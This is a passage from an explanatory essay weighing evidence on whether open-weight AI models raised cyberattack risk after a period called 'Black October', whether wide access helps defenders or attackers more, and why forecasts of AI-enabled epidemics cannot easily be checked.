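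Lambert reconsidered his argument on October 30, after a wave of critical software flaws that some called "Black October". He largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous about it. He now expected the whole software industry to be forced into an expensive change, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He still saw a big difference between extra work for technology companies and the failure of public infrastructure. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to those who run large digital products.

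Neither Lambert nor the people he criticised had said how much damage, by what date, would prove them wrong. One person could call a year with several billion dollars in extra losses a disaster, while another could call it more or less fine. *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts "some number of billions of dollars in damage" from criminals who use open-weight models, and treats this as a danger on which society can wait and see. Halstead and Righetti's estimate for worms is also billions of dollars a year, but they see it as a reason for companies to test models for the relevant ability and consider precautions. The dispute is therefore partly about how much loss is acceptable.

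GLM-5.3's release also differed from a hypothetical leak in April. By late August, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months to find and repair flaws, which Fasano and colleagues give as the purpose of its limited release. If the defenders' work prevented serious attacks, an April leak could still have been a disaster.

Two months is also a short test period. Even if the chance of a disaster were 20% a year, there would be a 96% chance of none between late August and late October. Investigators might fail to trace an attack to a model that someone ran privately. The lack of a known disaster is therefore strong evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but only weak evidence against the view that the yearly risk had risen.

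### Whether wide access helps defenders most

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. His company had recently used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* says that without open-weight models, only a few wealthy organisations would have the strongest defensive tools. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that the current restrictions on Mythos are likely to harm security in the long run.

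Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that Delangue's argument was overstated. He said attackers move faster than defenders because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. He thinks the industry should not publish models with dangerous abilities. SaferAI's numerical models cannot settle the disagreement because they hold defences constant while attackers improve. Delangue's company, Hugging Face, has a commercial interest in the outcome because its business depends on people sharing models.

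The two men may be describing different defenders. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run GLM-5.2 during an emergency, but a hospital mostly needs to install other companies' fixes. If an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw revealed by a newly published fix, and the hospital takes 60 days to install it, the hospital is exposed for 58 days. If an open-weight model helped its staff install the fix in 30 days, the exposure would fall substantially but still last 28 days.

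Better data could narrow the disagreement. A newsletter on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, suggests tracking how many previously unknown flaws each new model finds, how serious they are, whether the number is rising or falling, and whether software companies fix them. If the number rose at first and then fell while companies fixed flaws promptly, that would support Delangue, because it would suggest that defenders were leaving fewer flaws to find. His case would also be stronger if small hospitals and utilities suffered fewer break-ins after a capable open-weight model came out.

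Papadatos's case would be stronger if attacks on known flaws increased soon after such a release and mainly hit organisations that were slow to install fixes. It would also be stronger if investigators started finding open-weight models in attackers' files much more often. Because attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI, researchers would need to compare organisations that could use the new models for defence with similar ones that couldn't.

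So far the evidence fits both views. Lambert points to an exponential rise in disclosed flaws, but this could mean that defenders are repairing more software or that attackers have more flaws to choose from. Mosk's study of companies with early access to Mythos Preview comes closest to a proper comparison, but it concerned a closed model that ordinary attackers could not use.

### Why nobody can check these probabilities

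A weather forecaster who often gives a 70% chance of rain soon finds out whether it rains on about 70% of those days. Nobody can check a yearly 0.3% chance of an epidemic this way. A decade would probably pass without an epidemic whether the true figure was 0.3% or 1.5%, so ten years without one would be very little evidence of which estimate was better.

The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the laboratory trial, a quarter of the participants put the chance of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, probabilities of 0.005% and 1% correspond to five and 1,000 expected deaths.

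Researchers can test forecasters on related questions with known answers, but the results are not very reassuring. Participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match virologists years later than it did. Those in the later survey expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Because the first group underestimated AI and the second overestimated it, there is no simple way to correct for these errors.

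Expertise in the subject did not help much either. Virologists predicted that 30% of the novices would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual results of 6.6% and 5.2%. However, the groups were small, and skill at predicting a trial may not carry over to predicting an epidemic.

Agreement among forecasters can also be misleading. Estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together after participants saw the trial results and one another's answers. The participants may have learned from the evidence or copied each other. Halstead and Righetti gave their participants an early version of their report, so it is not surprising that the answers broadly agreed with it.

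The comparisons within a survey may be more reliable than the probabilities. If the experts put every epidemic risk ten times too high, their 1.25% and 0.4% should be 0.125% and 0.04%, but the safeguards would still remove about two thirds of the risk. This holds only if both estimates are off by the same factor.

Entirely new kinds of attack are the hardest to estimate. SaferAI starts from how often an attack happens today and estimates how much AI would increase that rate. If an attack has never happened, the starting rate is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero, so someone has to choose another figure without any record to base it on. SaferAI also warns that experts find it difficult to judge rare catastrophes, even though these may account for a large part of the expected harm.
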